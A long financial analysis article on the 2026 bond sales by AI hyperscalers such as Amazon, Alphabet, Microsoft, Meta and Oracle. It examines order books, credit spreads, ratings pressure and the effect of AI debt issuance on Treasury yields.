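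The £1 billion 100-year bond that Alphabet sold in February is the clearest case of a company finding new buyers abroad. It was the first bond of that length from a major technology company since Motorola's in 1997. Orders came to nearly ten times the amount on offer, and the main buyers were pension funds and insurers. At a yield of 6%, £100 due in a century is worth about 30p today, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from its interest payments. Regular interest suits a buyer that has to pay pensions every year, but the buyer has to trust Alphabet to keep paying for decades.

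Jackson and Liu put the spread at about 120 basis points over ten-year UK government bonds. Some of that may be extra yield for lending longer than ten years, so it isn't directly comparable with the spread on Alphabet's 40-year dollar bonds. We also can't conclude from the order book that Alphabet could have sold £10 billion at the same price, because some investors may have ordered more than they wanted, and the sale was less than a tenth the size of Alphabet's dollar sale that month.

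A large borrower can quickly saturate a small bond market. In the US, a company needs about $175 billion of debt to make up 2.3% of the index. In a $500 billion market, it needs only $11.5 billion, and Amazon's C$14 billion sale in June was nearly that large. After one or two sales of that size, local funds may have as large a share of their portfolios in a company's bonds as US funds do.

Selling bonds in another currency also helps only if it reaches different investors. A global insurer that limits Amazon to 2% of its assets may count Amazon's dollar, euro and sterling bonds together, so a euro sale would use up the same limit as a dollar sale. A Canadian-dollar sale, however, brings in new money from a Canadian pension fund that buys only bonds in that currency.

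Europe probably still had room for more AI debt in August. Lynam said it had contributed less than she would expect. Amazon and Alphabet were already the year's largest non-financial corporate borrowers in the euro area, but the dollar market had taken much more AI debt. Spreads on hyperscalers' euro bonds had also risen, so European investors were already demanding more compensation to hold them.

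### Could the price stop mattering?

Reschke's view could prove wrong even if a sale at any price counts as success. Limits on how much of one issuer's debt investors can hold could leave a company unable to sell its bonds, even at a higher yield.

The companies would probably be willing to pay much more to borrow. Queen suggests that if they expect returns of 30% to 50% on AI investment, they may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points. Lynam also thinks slightly more expensive debt would still be worth it. So if a hyperscaler abandoned a sale after a small rise in spreads, the reason would more likely be a shortage of buyers than the cost.

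A company that cuts, postpones or withdraws a bond sale may have run out of buyers, or it may just think borrowing is too expensive. If the banks had already raised the spread and orders barely rose, investors had probably reached their limit. If the company refused to raise the spread, the sale failed over price, and Reschke's view would still hold. A limit might also affect only one maturity, for example if a company had to drop its 40-year bond but sold the shorter ones easily.

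None of the main hyperscaler sales before Reschke's interview failed in this way. Amazon increased the size of its March sale, and Alphabet drew $115 billion of orders in August at a wider spread than in February, which is hard to explain if most buyers had no room for more AI debt. Even the poorly received bonds for Meta's Texas data centre raised the full $12.5 billion.

Those sales show that investors could buy $20 billion to $37 billion of debt at a time, but they don't show that investors would have bought $60 billion. Banks that know the big funds can hold little more can also advise a smaller sale from the start.

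## Did later bond sales bear the view out?

Between the interview and early December 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all borrowed again, and orders exceeded the amount on offer in every sale with a published order book. Prices varied much more than demand did. Microsoft paid a spread of 95 basis points and Meta paid 220 on 30-year dollar bonds sold five days apart.

| Sale | Size | Largest reported orders | Cover ratio |
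|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sterling, 9 September | £4.25 billion | £12 billion | 2.8 (peak), 2.5 (final) |
| Microsoft, dollars, 29 October | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 |
| Alphabet, euros, 2 November | €6 billion | – | – |
| Meta, dollars, 3 November | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 (peak) |
| Meta, euros, 4 November | €9 billion | €53 billion | 5.9 |

### Amazon tries sterling

Amazon went first, two weeks after the interview, with its first bonds in sterling. Bahceli reports in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* that the company raised £4.25 billion, slightly more than expected. A three-year bond raised £1.25 billion, and bonds of six, 12 and 19 years raised £1 billion each, at yields from about 5.2% to 6.7%. Orders reached about £12 billion, then fell by roughly 11% to just over £10.65 billion when the banks offered a lower yield. In July, Amazon had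 lost 34% of its orders, so the sterling buyers either cared less about a slightly lower yield or had inflated their orders less.

Final orders were 2.5 times the amount sold, compared with about five times for Alphabet's £5.5 billion sterling sale in February. Gordon Shannon of TwentyFour Asset Management said "demand is not unlimited" and blamed the weaker orders on investors' concern about hyperscalers' constant borrowing.

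Alphabet's £1 billion 100-year bond explains part of the drop, because it drew orders for nearly ten times its size. Orders for Alphabet's other four bonds came to about four times the amount sold. A fall from four times to 2.5 times is still large, especially for a company that had never borrowed in sterling before.

### Microsoft's first bonds since 2017

No hyperscaler sold ordinary dollar bonds between Alphabet's sale on 6 August and late October, so investor appetite went untested in the biggest market for two months after Reschke spoke. 华尔街见闻 reported in September that Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, forecast just one more hyperscaler bond sale in the fourth quarter.

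Microsoft ended the lull on 29 October, the day after its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that it would raise outside money "when we believe it is attractive to do so." 张 reported in *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%* that Microsoft wanted at least $25 billion from up to ten tranches, maturing in two to 40 years. Price talk on the 40-year bond was up to 135 basis points. JPMorgan, Reschke's employer, was one of the three lead banks, so it again had an interest in the outcome.

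*Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) puts orders for Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale at $115 billion, or 4.6 times the amount sold, though that figure could be either the peak or the final total. The banks cut the spread by as much as 30 basis points, to 105 on the 40-year bond. Microsoft did not increase the size of the sale, whereas Amazon had sold more in response to similar demand in March.

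*Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives final spreads of 45 basis points on the five-year bond, 65 on the ten-year and 95 on the 30-year. The next day all three traded 2 to 3 basis points wider, although updates from Amazon and Intel had just unsettled technology investors. That change is well below Siani's average of 8 basis points, so the banks had priced the bonds about right.

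The concession is harder to estimate because Microsoft's existing bonds were old. One due in 2057 traded that week at a spread of 74 basis points, 21 less than the new 30-year bond. But the old bond's coupon is only 4.5%, so at its yield of 6.07% it costs about 78% of face value, and holders could claim the full amount in a default. Investors will usually accept a slightly lower spread for that protection, so the true concession was probably below 21 basis points. BNY estimated concessions of a little over 20 basis points for Amazon's and Alphabet's long bonds over the summer.

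Despite its low spread, Microsoft's ten-year bond has a coupon of 5.55%, higher than Alphabet's 5.45% in August and Amazon's 5.30% in July, because Treasury yields had risen. Brett Kozlowski of GW&K attributed the strong demand to both yields above 6% and the rarity of long bonds with a AAA rating. Some buyers may therefore have cared more about the total yield than the spread, and could lose interest if Treasury yields fall.

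### Why did a AAA borrower open at 135?

Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only US companies with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P. Yet Microsoft's price talk on the 40-year bond was only 10 basis points below Amazon's in July and 20 below Alphabet's in August.

Much of the opening spread was a bargaining position. At the final price, Microsoft paid 20 basis points less than Amazon had and 25 less than Alphabet. The banks probably also opened cautiously because Microsoft hadn't sold bonds in nine years, so they had little recent pricing to guide them.

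Investors were probably also thinking about future borrowing, which a credit rating doesn't cover. Microsoft had spent more than $50 billion on capital projects in the latest quarter and told investors that its spending would accelerate the following year. The spread on its 2057 bond rose by about 15 basis points during October. No hyperscaler sold dollar bonds that month until the 29th, so new supply can't explain most of the rise. Investors must have been anticipating future bond sales or worrying about AI spending itself, and these explanations are hard to separate even for a company that had barely borrowed.

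Investors can't have worried much about repayment. Microsoft expects positive free cash flow in the financial year to June 2027, while the other hyperscalers have all started to burn cash, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Microsoft also paid a lower spread than in 2017, when its 40-year bond priced at 140 basis points, though spreads were wider across the market then.

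### Five sales in a week

Oracle followed with $10 billion, Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds on 2 November, and Meta borrowed in dollars the next day and in euros the day after. Including Microsoft's, that made five sales by four companies. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) puts their total at $50 billion plus €15 billion, or nearly $67 billion.

Meta gave investors little warning that it would borrow. About two weeks earlier, its chief financial officer had told analysts that the company had no specific financing plans to announce (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*). The dollar sale still attracted peak orders of $58 billion (金融界, 2026, *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍*). The banks first offered the longest bond, due in 2056, at a spread of 250 basis points, then cut the spread to 220.

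That is nearly 90 basis points more than Meta paid in April, or almost $9 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed. Orders peaked at 3.9 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.8 times in April. This sale fits Reschke's view best of all the autumn sales, because relative demand hardly changed but investors wanted to be paid much more. In dollars, though, both the orders and the sale were about 40% smaller than in April, so the sale doesn't show that Meta could have sold another $25 billion at 220 basis points.

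Meta paid more than its credit rating explains. S&P rates it AA-, one grade below Amazon, which paid a spread of 125 basis points on a 40-year bond in July. But S&P had just cut Meta's outlook from stable to negative, and the company had reported free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion for the third quarter, according to 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. Meta was also planning to raise up to $97.5 billion more, partly by selling shares. Selling shares protects bondholders, but a company that needs that much money may well sell more bonds too.

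Meta's euro bond sale drew €53 billion in orders, beating the previous record for a European corporate bond sale, the €31 billion that the brewer AB InBev drew in 2016, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026). Meta had planned to raise about $20 billion in the two currencies together. It raised about $25 billion, selling roughly twice as much in euros as the plan implied.

The price probably explains the record. 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026) reports price talk of about 140 basis points over mid-swaps, the usual benchmark for euro bonds, on the shortest tranche and about 370 on the longest. Meta eventually paid 135 on a bond of just over six years. Alphabet had paid 90 on a six-year bond two days earlier, so Meta's spread was 1.5 times as high. Ehsan's *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (2026) gives a slightly lower multiple, perhaps because it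 compares a different mix of maturities. Alex Temple, a portfolio manager at Allspring, said the bonds were so cheap for their rating that it was hard not to take part, but he remained cautious because of the money companies would need in 2027.

A leading explanation for why Amazon's July sale drew so few orders was that it surprised investors. Meta gave no clear warning either, yet its sale drew many orders. But Meta sold just after Microsoft had reopened the market, and it offered a much higher spread, so surprise may still hurt a company that tries to borrow at a normal price.

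### Other currencies, other buyers

Alphabet told investors in August it planned two US dollar bond sales a year, and it kept to that by borrowing in other currencies. On 12 November it offered its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, with JPMorgan and HSBC as global coordinators. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reports initial yields of 4.60% to 5.50% in Hong Kong dollars and 2.75% to 4.00% in Singapore dollars.

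The early orders look less impressive without those of the banks running the sale.

| | Hong Kong dollars | Singapore dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | HK$8 billion | S$1.5 billion |
| Early orders | HK$24 billion | S$2.5 billion |
| Of which from lead banks | HK$12.78 billion | S$0.79 billion |
| Cover ratio with lead banks | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Cover ratio without them | 1.4 | 1.1 |

These were only the morning's orders, so outside investors may have ordered more by the end of the day. But their morning orders barely covered the Singapore part, and the two sales had a combined minimum of only about $2.2 billion. Markets of this size can't absorb much of the borrowing that would otherwise go to the dollar market.

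Amazon returned to the dollar bond market on 1 December with $13 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. It had kept open the option of such a sale in July. According to Moltzen, Amazon then spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, while its operating cash flow was $42.4 billion. The bonds mature in January 2030 and pay 0.75% a year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Investors accept this low rate because they gain if Amazon's shares rise more than 30%.

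The low interest rate therefore doesn't show that lenders had become less cautious. At the 5.20% that Microsoft pays on its five-year bond, Amazon would pay about $580 million more in interest a year, or $1.8 billion more by maturity. But Amazon is spending $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts to limit shareholder dilution, which uses up most of that saving. Convertible bonds also attract different investors from ordinary ones, so the sale is weak evidence of how many more ordinary Amazon bonds the market would take.

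Weaker borrowers found it harder to raise money. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer large concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Jack Janasiewicz, a strategist at Natixis, told Bloomberg that the market was still open, but not to everyone. So Reschke's confidence that AI bonds would find buyers held up well for the hyperscalers but less well for lower-rated companies.

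### Could investors have guessed the price?

Reschke's remark implies that nobody knows the price in advance. On the morning of a sale, investors come close to knowing.

| Dollar sale | Longest bond | Price talk (basis points) | Final spread | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, July | 40 years | 145 | 125 | 20 |
| Alphabet, August | 40 years | 155 | 130 | 25 |
| Microsoft, October | 40 years | 135 | 105 | 30 |
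| Meta, November | 30 years | 250 | 220 | 30 |

Subtracting 25 basis points from the price talk would have predicted the final spread to within five basis points every time. Hotchkiss and colleagues found the same average cut for ordinary companies, so hyperscaler sales follow the usual pattern even when the market is nervous.

The price was much harder to predict a few months ahead. In late July, default swaps on Alphabet, Amazon and Meta cost similar amounts, so few traders can have expected Meta to pay a spread of 220 basis points on a 30-year bond by November. Papai, who trades this debt, misjudged the number of sales only weeks before they happened.

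Spreads seem to move mostly between sales. 财联社's *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese newswire report, says that Goldman Sachs found concessions of up to 18 basis points on AI deals. If that limit applied to Meta's 2056 bond, Meta's comparable bonds must already have been trading at a spread of about 200 basis points. Investors would then have pushed the spread up through everyday trading before the sale, which mainly confirmed it.

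The results of a sale are also specific to the company. Microsoft's 95 basis points was a poor guide to Meta's 220 five days later, and Alphabet's 90 in euros didn't set the price for Meta two days afterwards. Reschke spoke of investors' appetite for AI bonds as a group, but by November those bonds no longer had much of a common price to test.

### How much has the price risen since August?

Other companies' borrowing costs barely reflected the strain. The average investment-grade spread widened by only one basis point between 15 August and 15 October, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of Papai's October report. In the early stages of two previous rounds of US interest-rate rises, it had widened by 15 and 27 basis points.

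Papai's figures also imply that nine AI companies had an average spread roughly 33 to 42 basis points above that of the other companies in the investment-grade index in mid-October. The nine were the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro and Broadcom. When he took them out of the index, the average spread fell by 2 to 2.5 basis points. They made up just over 6% of the index, so the estimate comes from dividing 2 or 2.5 by 0.06.

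A year earlier, the nine made up slightly under 4% of the index, and removing them raised the average by half a basis point, so they were paying at least 12 basis points less than other companies. What they paid relative to other companies therefore rose by around 50 basis points in a year, close to Papai's own figure for the widening in AI spreads.

Reschke's premium of 55 basis points covered only the hyperscalers, so the lower October figure doesn't mean that AI debt had become cheaper. But it also doesn't indicate a general rise in premiums in the weeks after he spoke. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt did rise, from 213 basis points in August to a record 261 in October.

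The November sales are harder to compare with August's because no hyperscaler sold ordinary dollar bonds in both months. Microsoft paid less than Alphabet had in August, as its higher rating would suggest. Meta paid nearly 90 basis points more than in April, but some of that increase must predate the interview. If Meta's spread had risen by the same 35 basis points as Alphabet's over the spring and summer, more than half of the increase came later. That split is a guess, but it is fairly clear that borrowing costs rose modestly for the safest borrower and steeply for Meta, whose cash flow had turned negative.

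### Goldman's count and the supply to come

On 8 November, 财联社 reported that Goldman Sachs had warned that spreads were clearly more likely to widen than narrow before December. Goldman counted $296 billion of hyperscaler bonds so far in 2026, already above the top of its full-year forecast. That total is plausible, because BNP Paribas had counted $220 billion by 10 August, and adding Amazon's sterling sale and the $67 billion from the busy week gives $293 billion.

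JPMorgan's strategists did better with their August forecast of $317 billion for the year. The total had reached about $311 billion by early December, including Alphabet's Asian bonds and Amazon's convertibles. Amazon had already paid concessions of 13 to 19 basis points in July, so the 18-basis-point concessions in Goldman's warning weren't new.

Goldman was calmer about prices in its outlook for 2027, published on 18 November. It expects spreads to widen only slightly, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026), and attributes the widening to elections and energy risks as well as heavy supply. It also expects AI debt to keep diverging from the rest of the market and advises investors to hold less technology debt than the index does. It forecasts that US companies will sell a record $2.4 trillion of investment-grade bonds, or $1.15 trillion after repayments.

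In September, Papai had estimated that hyperscalers and chipmakers would sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027, though this was his own estimate and not Goldman's official forecast. He assumed that hyperscalers would have capital expenditure of $930 billion, borrow 37.5% of it and raise 70% of that borrowing in dollars. That gives $244 billion of dollar bonds, and he added $50 billion to $75 billion for chipmakers. The total is $294 billion to $319 billion, which is somewhat less than $340 billion but still more than a quarter of the net supply in Goldman's outlook.

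Broader forecasts are higher but hard to compare. Goldman Sachs Asset Management expects AI-related debt sales to exceed $600 billion in 2027, according to IANS's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026). Moltzen counted more than $680 billion of debt for the buildout by October 2026, so the two totals can't cover the same borrowing.

Investors will need new money for nearly all of these bonds. Papai found that only about $45 billion of hyperscaler and chipmaker debt matures in 2027 and 2028 combined. Banks also borrow heavily, but they repay far more, which gives investors cash to lend again. The research firm CreditSights recommended Meta's euro bonds as a way to diversify but told investors to keep some money back because later sales might offer a better price, which becomes more likely as more investors hold back.

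## Does the cost of debt limit the AI buildout?

Hyperscalers had sold $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by 10 August, according to BNP Paribas. If all those bonds carried the 55-basis-point premium that Reschke called substantial, the companies would pay about $1.2 billion more in interest each year than other US companies would on the same debt. Amazon alone spent that much on property and equipment every day and a half in the third quarter.

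### A small part of the bill

The premium is tiny compared with what the companies spend. *AI Credit*, a report by the rating agency KBRA, puts the capital expenditure of seven AI companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, at $574 billion through June 2026, apparently over twelve months. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for $511 billion of that, or about 89%. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in its last financial year, which brings the total for the five hyperscalers to roughly $567 billion. The premium is about 0.2% of that total, and a slightly smaller share of the $750 billion that Goldman Sachs projects for 2026.

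Higher borrowing costs haven't visibly led AI companies to build less. Alphabet raised its spending forecast in late July, when investors were already asking for wider spreads. The companies do still look for cheap money. Microsoft said it would raise money when it found the terms attractive, and Amazon sold convertible bonds that pay only 0.75%. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore went a little too far when he described AI companies as "almost yield-agnostic" borrowers because they expect such high returns, as reported in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026).

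The cost grows if the premium doubles and the companies keep borrowing.

| Debt that carries the premium | Extra interest a year at 55 basis points | Extra interest a year at 110 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| $220 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5.5 billion | $11 billion |
| $2 trillion | $11 billion | $22 billion |

The hyperscalers would owe about $2 trillion if they used all the extra borrowing capacity that JPMorgan's researchers estimated in August. A doubled premium on that debt would cost only about 2% of the $1.1 trillion that the bank expects them to spend in 2027. But total interest at 6.25% would be $125 billion a year, or about a seventh of the operating cash flow that JPMorgan forecasts for 2027. The companies' cash flow would probably have grown by the time they owed so much, but if AI earned less than they hoped, they would have to spend on interest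 some of the money they had meant for chips.

A wider spread also takes years to feed fully into a company's interest costs. Most of these bonds pay a fixed coupon, so a company that borrowed in February pays nothing extra on that debt when its spread widens in August. The companies have little existing debt to refinance before 2029, so the wider spread applies almost entirely to new borrowing.

### Who feels it first?

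A company that funds most of its construction with its own cash can tolerate expensive debt much better than one that borrows nearly everything. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and brings in $850 million a year after running costs. A developer borrows 85% of the cost, the average JPMorgan expects, while a hyperscaler building the same data centre borrows 35%.

| Interest rate | Developer's interest | What the developer keeps | Hyperscaler's interest |
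|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $510 million | $340 million | $210 million |
| 8% | $680 million | $170 million | $280 million |
| 10% | $850 million | Nothing | $350 million |

The developer put in $1.5 billion of its own money. Before tax and repayments, it earns 23% a year on that money if the interest rate is 6%, and 11% if the rate is 8%. Few developers would take the construction risk for much less than 11%. The hyperscaler pays $70 million more at 8% than at 6%, which is a small amount for a $10 billion project, and it probably expects to earn far more from the computing than a landlord gets in rent.

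A developer can ask its tenant for higher rent. To keep $340 million at an interest rate of 8%, this developer would need 20% more income from the building. A hyperscaler tenant would bear the developer's higher debt cost through its rent. If the tenant is a startup short of cash, the project may not go ahead.

### Oracle's expensive money

Oracle is much larger than a typical developer, but its finances resemble a developer's more than Alphabet's do. According to Ranganathan in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion is about 4.3 times its annual earnings (EBITDA), while the ratio is below one for each of the other four hyperscalers. Oracle has also signed leases of 15 to 19 years on data centres that it rents out under contracts of up to five years.

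S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* quotes the agency admitting that it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. S&P had forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion for the year to May 2027, but Oracle told it to expect $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P now expects Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more that year than it takes in. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue, so Oracle's ability to repay its debt depends heavily on another company that has to keep raising money.

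Another downgrade by S&P would cut Oracle's debt to junk. Andrew Chang, an analyst at the agency, expects the debt to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA by his measure, and said S&P could lower the rating if the ratio stayed above 4.5. Earnings just 2% below his forecast would bring the ratio to about that level. Ranganathan also found that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data centre, and the interest on a $10 billion credit line, depend on Oracle's rating. A downgrade could therefore raise Oracle's costs suddenly rather than gradually.

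A downgrade to junk would also affect the bond market. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Oracle is the second-largest non-financial borrower in Bloomberg's US corporate index, after Amazon. If enough agencies rated Oracle junk, funds that may own only investment-grade bonds would have to sell their Oracle bonds. This was not imminent in early August, when Moody's and Fitch both rated Oracle one grade higher than S&P did.

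Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that S&P had already been too lenient. On a call after the downgrade, S&P said that Oracle and SpaceX were "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade" but that it was giving Oracle time to prove its business case. Koharki, an accounting professor, pointed out that S&P's forecasts have Oracle's debt rising 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs rising only 271%. That implies the average interest rate will fall by more than a quarter over that period, even though the rate on Oracle's new bonds has not fallen. S&P may have a reasonable explanation, since it counts future leases as debt and a company pays rent on those, not interest.

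JPMorgan's analysts cut their recommendation on Oracle's debt from overweight to neutral in October 2025 because they couldn't see how Oracle would pay for its plans, as *JPMorgan downgrades Oracle’s credit rating to Neutral on AI expansion costs* (2025) reports. By August 2026 Spear's team was back at overweight. The bank repeated an overweight rating in November, in *JPMORGAN stuft ORACLE CORP auf 'Overweight'* (2026), but that rating was for Oracle's shares. Shareholders gain far more than lenders do if the AI business works, so we can't infer from the share rating whether the bank still liked the bonds.

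### The November sale

On 2 November, Oracle raised $20 billion, half from bonds and half from new shares. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) lists the coupons on these bonds, and Simpson Thacher's *Oracle Completes $18 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2025) lists the coupons on the bonds Oracle sold 14 months earlier.

| Oracle's bonds | September 2025 | November 2026 |
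|---|---|---|
| About ten years | 5.200%, due 2035 | 8.000%, due 2037 |
| About 20 years | 5.875%, due 2045 | 8.650%, due 2046 |

Treasury yields had also risen, but by much less. Four days earlier, Microsoft had sold a ten-year bond with a coupon of 5.55% and a spread of 65 basis points, which implies a ten-year Treasury yield of about 4.9%. Oracle's 2037 bond therefore carried a spread of around 310 basis points. Across all five tranches, Oracle will pay $777 million a year in interest on $10 billion.

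Selling shares wasn't cheap either. Oracle sold 86.2 million at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price. At that closing price, the sale would have raised another $1.26 billion, slightly more than the 55-basis-point premium costs in a year on all $220 billion of hyperscaler bonds.

Oracle had announced on 28 October that it would raise no more than $20 billion from the capital markets, excluding refinancing, in the four financial years to May 2030. The November sale used up that allowance within a week. Oracle had also sold $20 billion of shares in the quarter to August, so the two sales together almost cover the $42 billion shortfall that S&P forecast for this financial year. In S&P's base case, Oracle's cash flow turns positive by the 2029 financial year. If Oracle keeps to the limit, it will have to cover any remaining shortfall before then with money from its customers,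 its suppliers or its existing cash.

Investors have some reason to doubt the promise, because Oracle said in June that it didn't expect to sell more debt in 2026 and then sold $10 billion of bonds in November. But they seem to have liked the limit. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026) reported that Oracle's shares slipped 3.5% before the market opened on the day of the sale. The shares rose about 6% the day after, according to Moadel's *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding Overhang* (2026).

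This is the best evidence so far that the cost of debt can restrain a hyperscaler, but it restrains only where the money comes from. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak this financial year and next, and plans to spend up to 70% more this year than last.

### SpaceX's short honeymoon

Oracle's borrowing costs climbed over more than a year, while SpaceX's climbed in about a month. After SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, the spread on some of them widened by as much as 66 basis points. On a ten-year bond, a move that large means a loss of nearly 5% for the holder, close to a year's interest. Selling the same $25 billion at spreads 66 basis points wider would add $165 million a year to SpaceX's interest payments.

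In late November, traders still priced the debt of both SpaceX and Oracle as junk despite their investment-grade ratings, according to Scott (2026).

SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to the AI developer Anthropic and to Alphabet, deals that S&P thinks also add to Oracle's competition. PPC Land reports that the Anthropic lease runs for only 180 days and that either side can cancel it at 90 days' notice. A lender for ten or 30 years can't count on rent that may stop within months, which helps explain why investors want more yield from SpaceX than from Amazon, whose older businesses earn money whatever happens to AI.

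### What companies do instead of selling bonds

More expensive bond financing slows the AI buildout only if other sources of money are also too expensive or too small. Companies have already turned to several of them.

Alphabet sold a great many shares in June, when it could easily have borrowed more, and Oracle has since raised $30 billion by selling shares. Selling shares doesn't in itself slow building, because it moves the risk from lenders to owners. But it gets harder as the share price falls. Oracle's shares lost half their value between June and early August, so by then raising the same amount took twice as many new shares.

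Customers and suppliers are also financing some of the equipment. Oracle expects customers to reimburse up to $25 billion of this year's capital expenditure, Ranganathan reports. It is asking for payment in advance, letting customers bring their own hardware and taking credit from its suppliers. S&P counts the advance payments in Oracle's favour, but they may help the buildout as a whole less, because many of those customers are AI developers that need outside money themselves. OpenAI has to raise the cash before it can pay Oracle early, and probably can't raise it as cheaply as Microsoft could.

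Private lenders are also financing data centres, and Nvidia is using its own balance sheet to back AI deals, according to Ma. This credit is less visible than public bonds and usually costs more. Meta's Louisiana campus shows that such credit can fund very large projects, at least when a strong company backs the rent.

There is much less evidence that expensive debt has delayed a project. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre because of concerns about Oracle's debt, but Blue Owl told Reuters that the debt had nothing to do with its decision. In September 2026 Oracle declared force majeure on another project, blaming events outside its control, and a source told Reuters that the problem was a late power supply. A delay caused mainly by the cost of debt remains possible, and companies would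 have good reason not to publicise one.

Weaker developers have had to pay more to borrow, as CleanSpark did for its Meta data centre, and some may have given up before trying to sell bonds. A poor credit rating can also cause trouble with utilities. They want to know that a customer will still be there to pay for the power plants built to serve it, so a company with weak credit may have to put up more money before it gets any electricity. Milwaukee NNS, a local news service, reports that Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data centre operators in one power company's territory.

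Little building would stop if the weakest borrowers could not borrow at all, judging by JPMorgan's count of the companies that finance AI and data centres. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* lists 31 issuers with more than $576 billion of bonds outstanding but only $5 billion of leveraged loans, the usual borrowing of weaker companies. The count leaves out private loans, and it includes Oracle among the strong borrowers, though a serious problem at Oracle would matter far more than the loss of a dozen small developers.

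### Do AI bonds raise Treasury yields?

A company that borrows at a spread of 100 basis points pays that much on top of the Treasury yield. If heavy issuance of AI bonds pushes that yield up, hyperscalers will pay more to borrow even if their spreads don't change, and so will homebuyers and the US government.

Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia of AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, tested this with daily data from January 2023 to October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), they compared days on which one of the five hyperscalers announced new dollar bonds with all other days. They excluded two Microsoft bond exchanges and two announcements that fell on the same day as major economic data, leaving 14 sales.

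The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. Inflation-adjusted yields accounted for 3.1 basis points of that difference, and expected inflation barely changed. The term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, rose by about 2.5 basis points, while expected short-term interest rates showed no clear change. Lu and Xia concluded that investors wanted more compensation for absorbing so many long bonds, and perhaps also expected AI to need more investment. They found little sign that the sales had changed investors' expectations about inflation or the Federal Reserve.

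Fourteen sales is a small sample. The ten-year yield rose by eight basis points on the day of Amazon's July sale, and leaving out that sale would lower the average from 3.8 to roughly 3.5. Investors usually have some warning of large sales, so part of the effect may come earlier and not be measured, as Lu and Xia acknowledge. Research by the BIS suggests that the effect of each sale is short-lived, so multiplying 3.8 by 14 to get half a percentage point would overstate how much hyperscalers have raised yields.

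An increase of 3.8 basis points adds $9.5 million a year to the interest on a $25 billion bond sale, a trivial amount for the borrower. The US Treasury sold about $800 billion of ten-, 20- and 30-year securities in the first three quarters of 2026. The same increase on all of them would have cost taxpayers about $300 million a year, so borrowers other than the AI companies would bear most of any lasting effect.

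### The hidden supply in swaps

Counting bonds may understate the pressure from AI borrowing. In February 2026, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas described other ways this borrowing can affect Treasuries (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*). They focused on duration, the sensitivity of a bond's price to interest rates, because investors who hold a lot of it want a higher yield.

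Long corporate bonds add directly to the amount of interest-rate risk, or duration, in the bond market. Wall Street forecasts for AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026 centred on about $300 billion. De Vere and colleagues estimated that this could add as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year Treasuries. That is about an eighth of what the Treasury's own issuance adds.

Private loans can have the same effect, although most have floating rates. A data centre owner that wants predictable interest payments signs a swap, under which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The other party then receives a fixed rate for years, as if it had bought a long bond. De Vere and colleagues thought such swaps might have added the equivalent of $50 billion of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Srini Ramaswamy, one of the three, later said the figure was probably higher,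 according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). It also reported that the Treasury had sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the past year, so $50 billion would be more than a third of an average quarter's sales.

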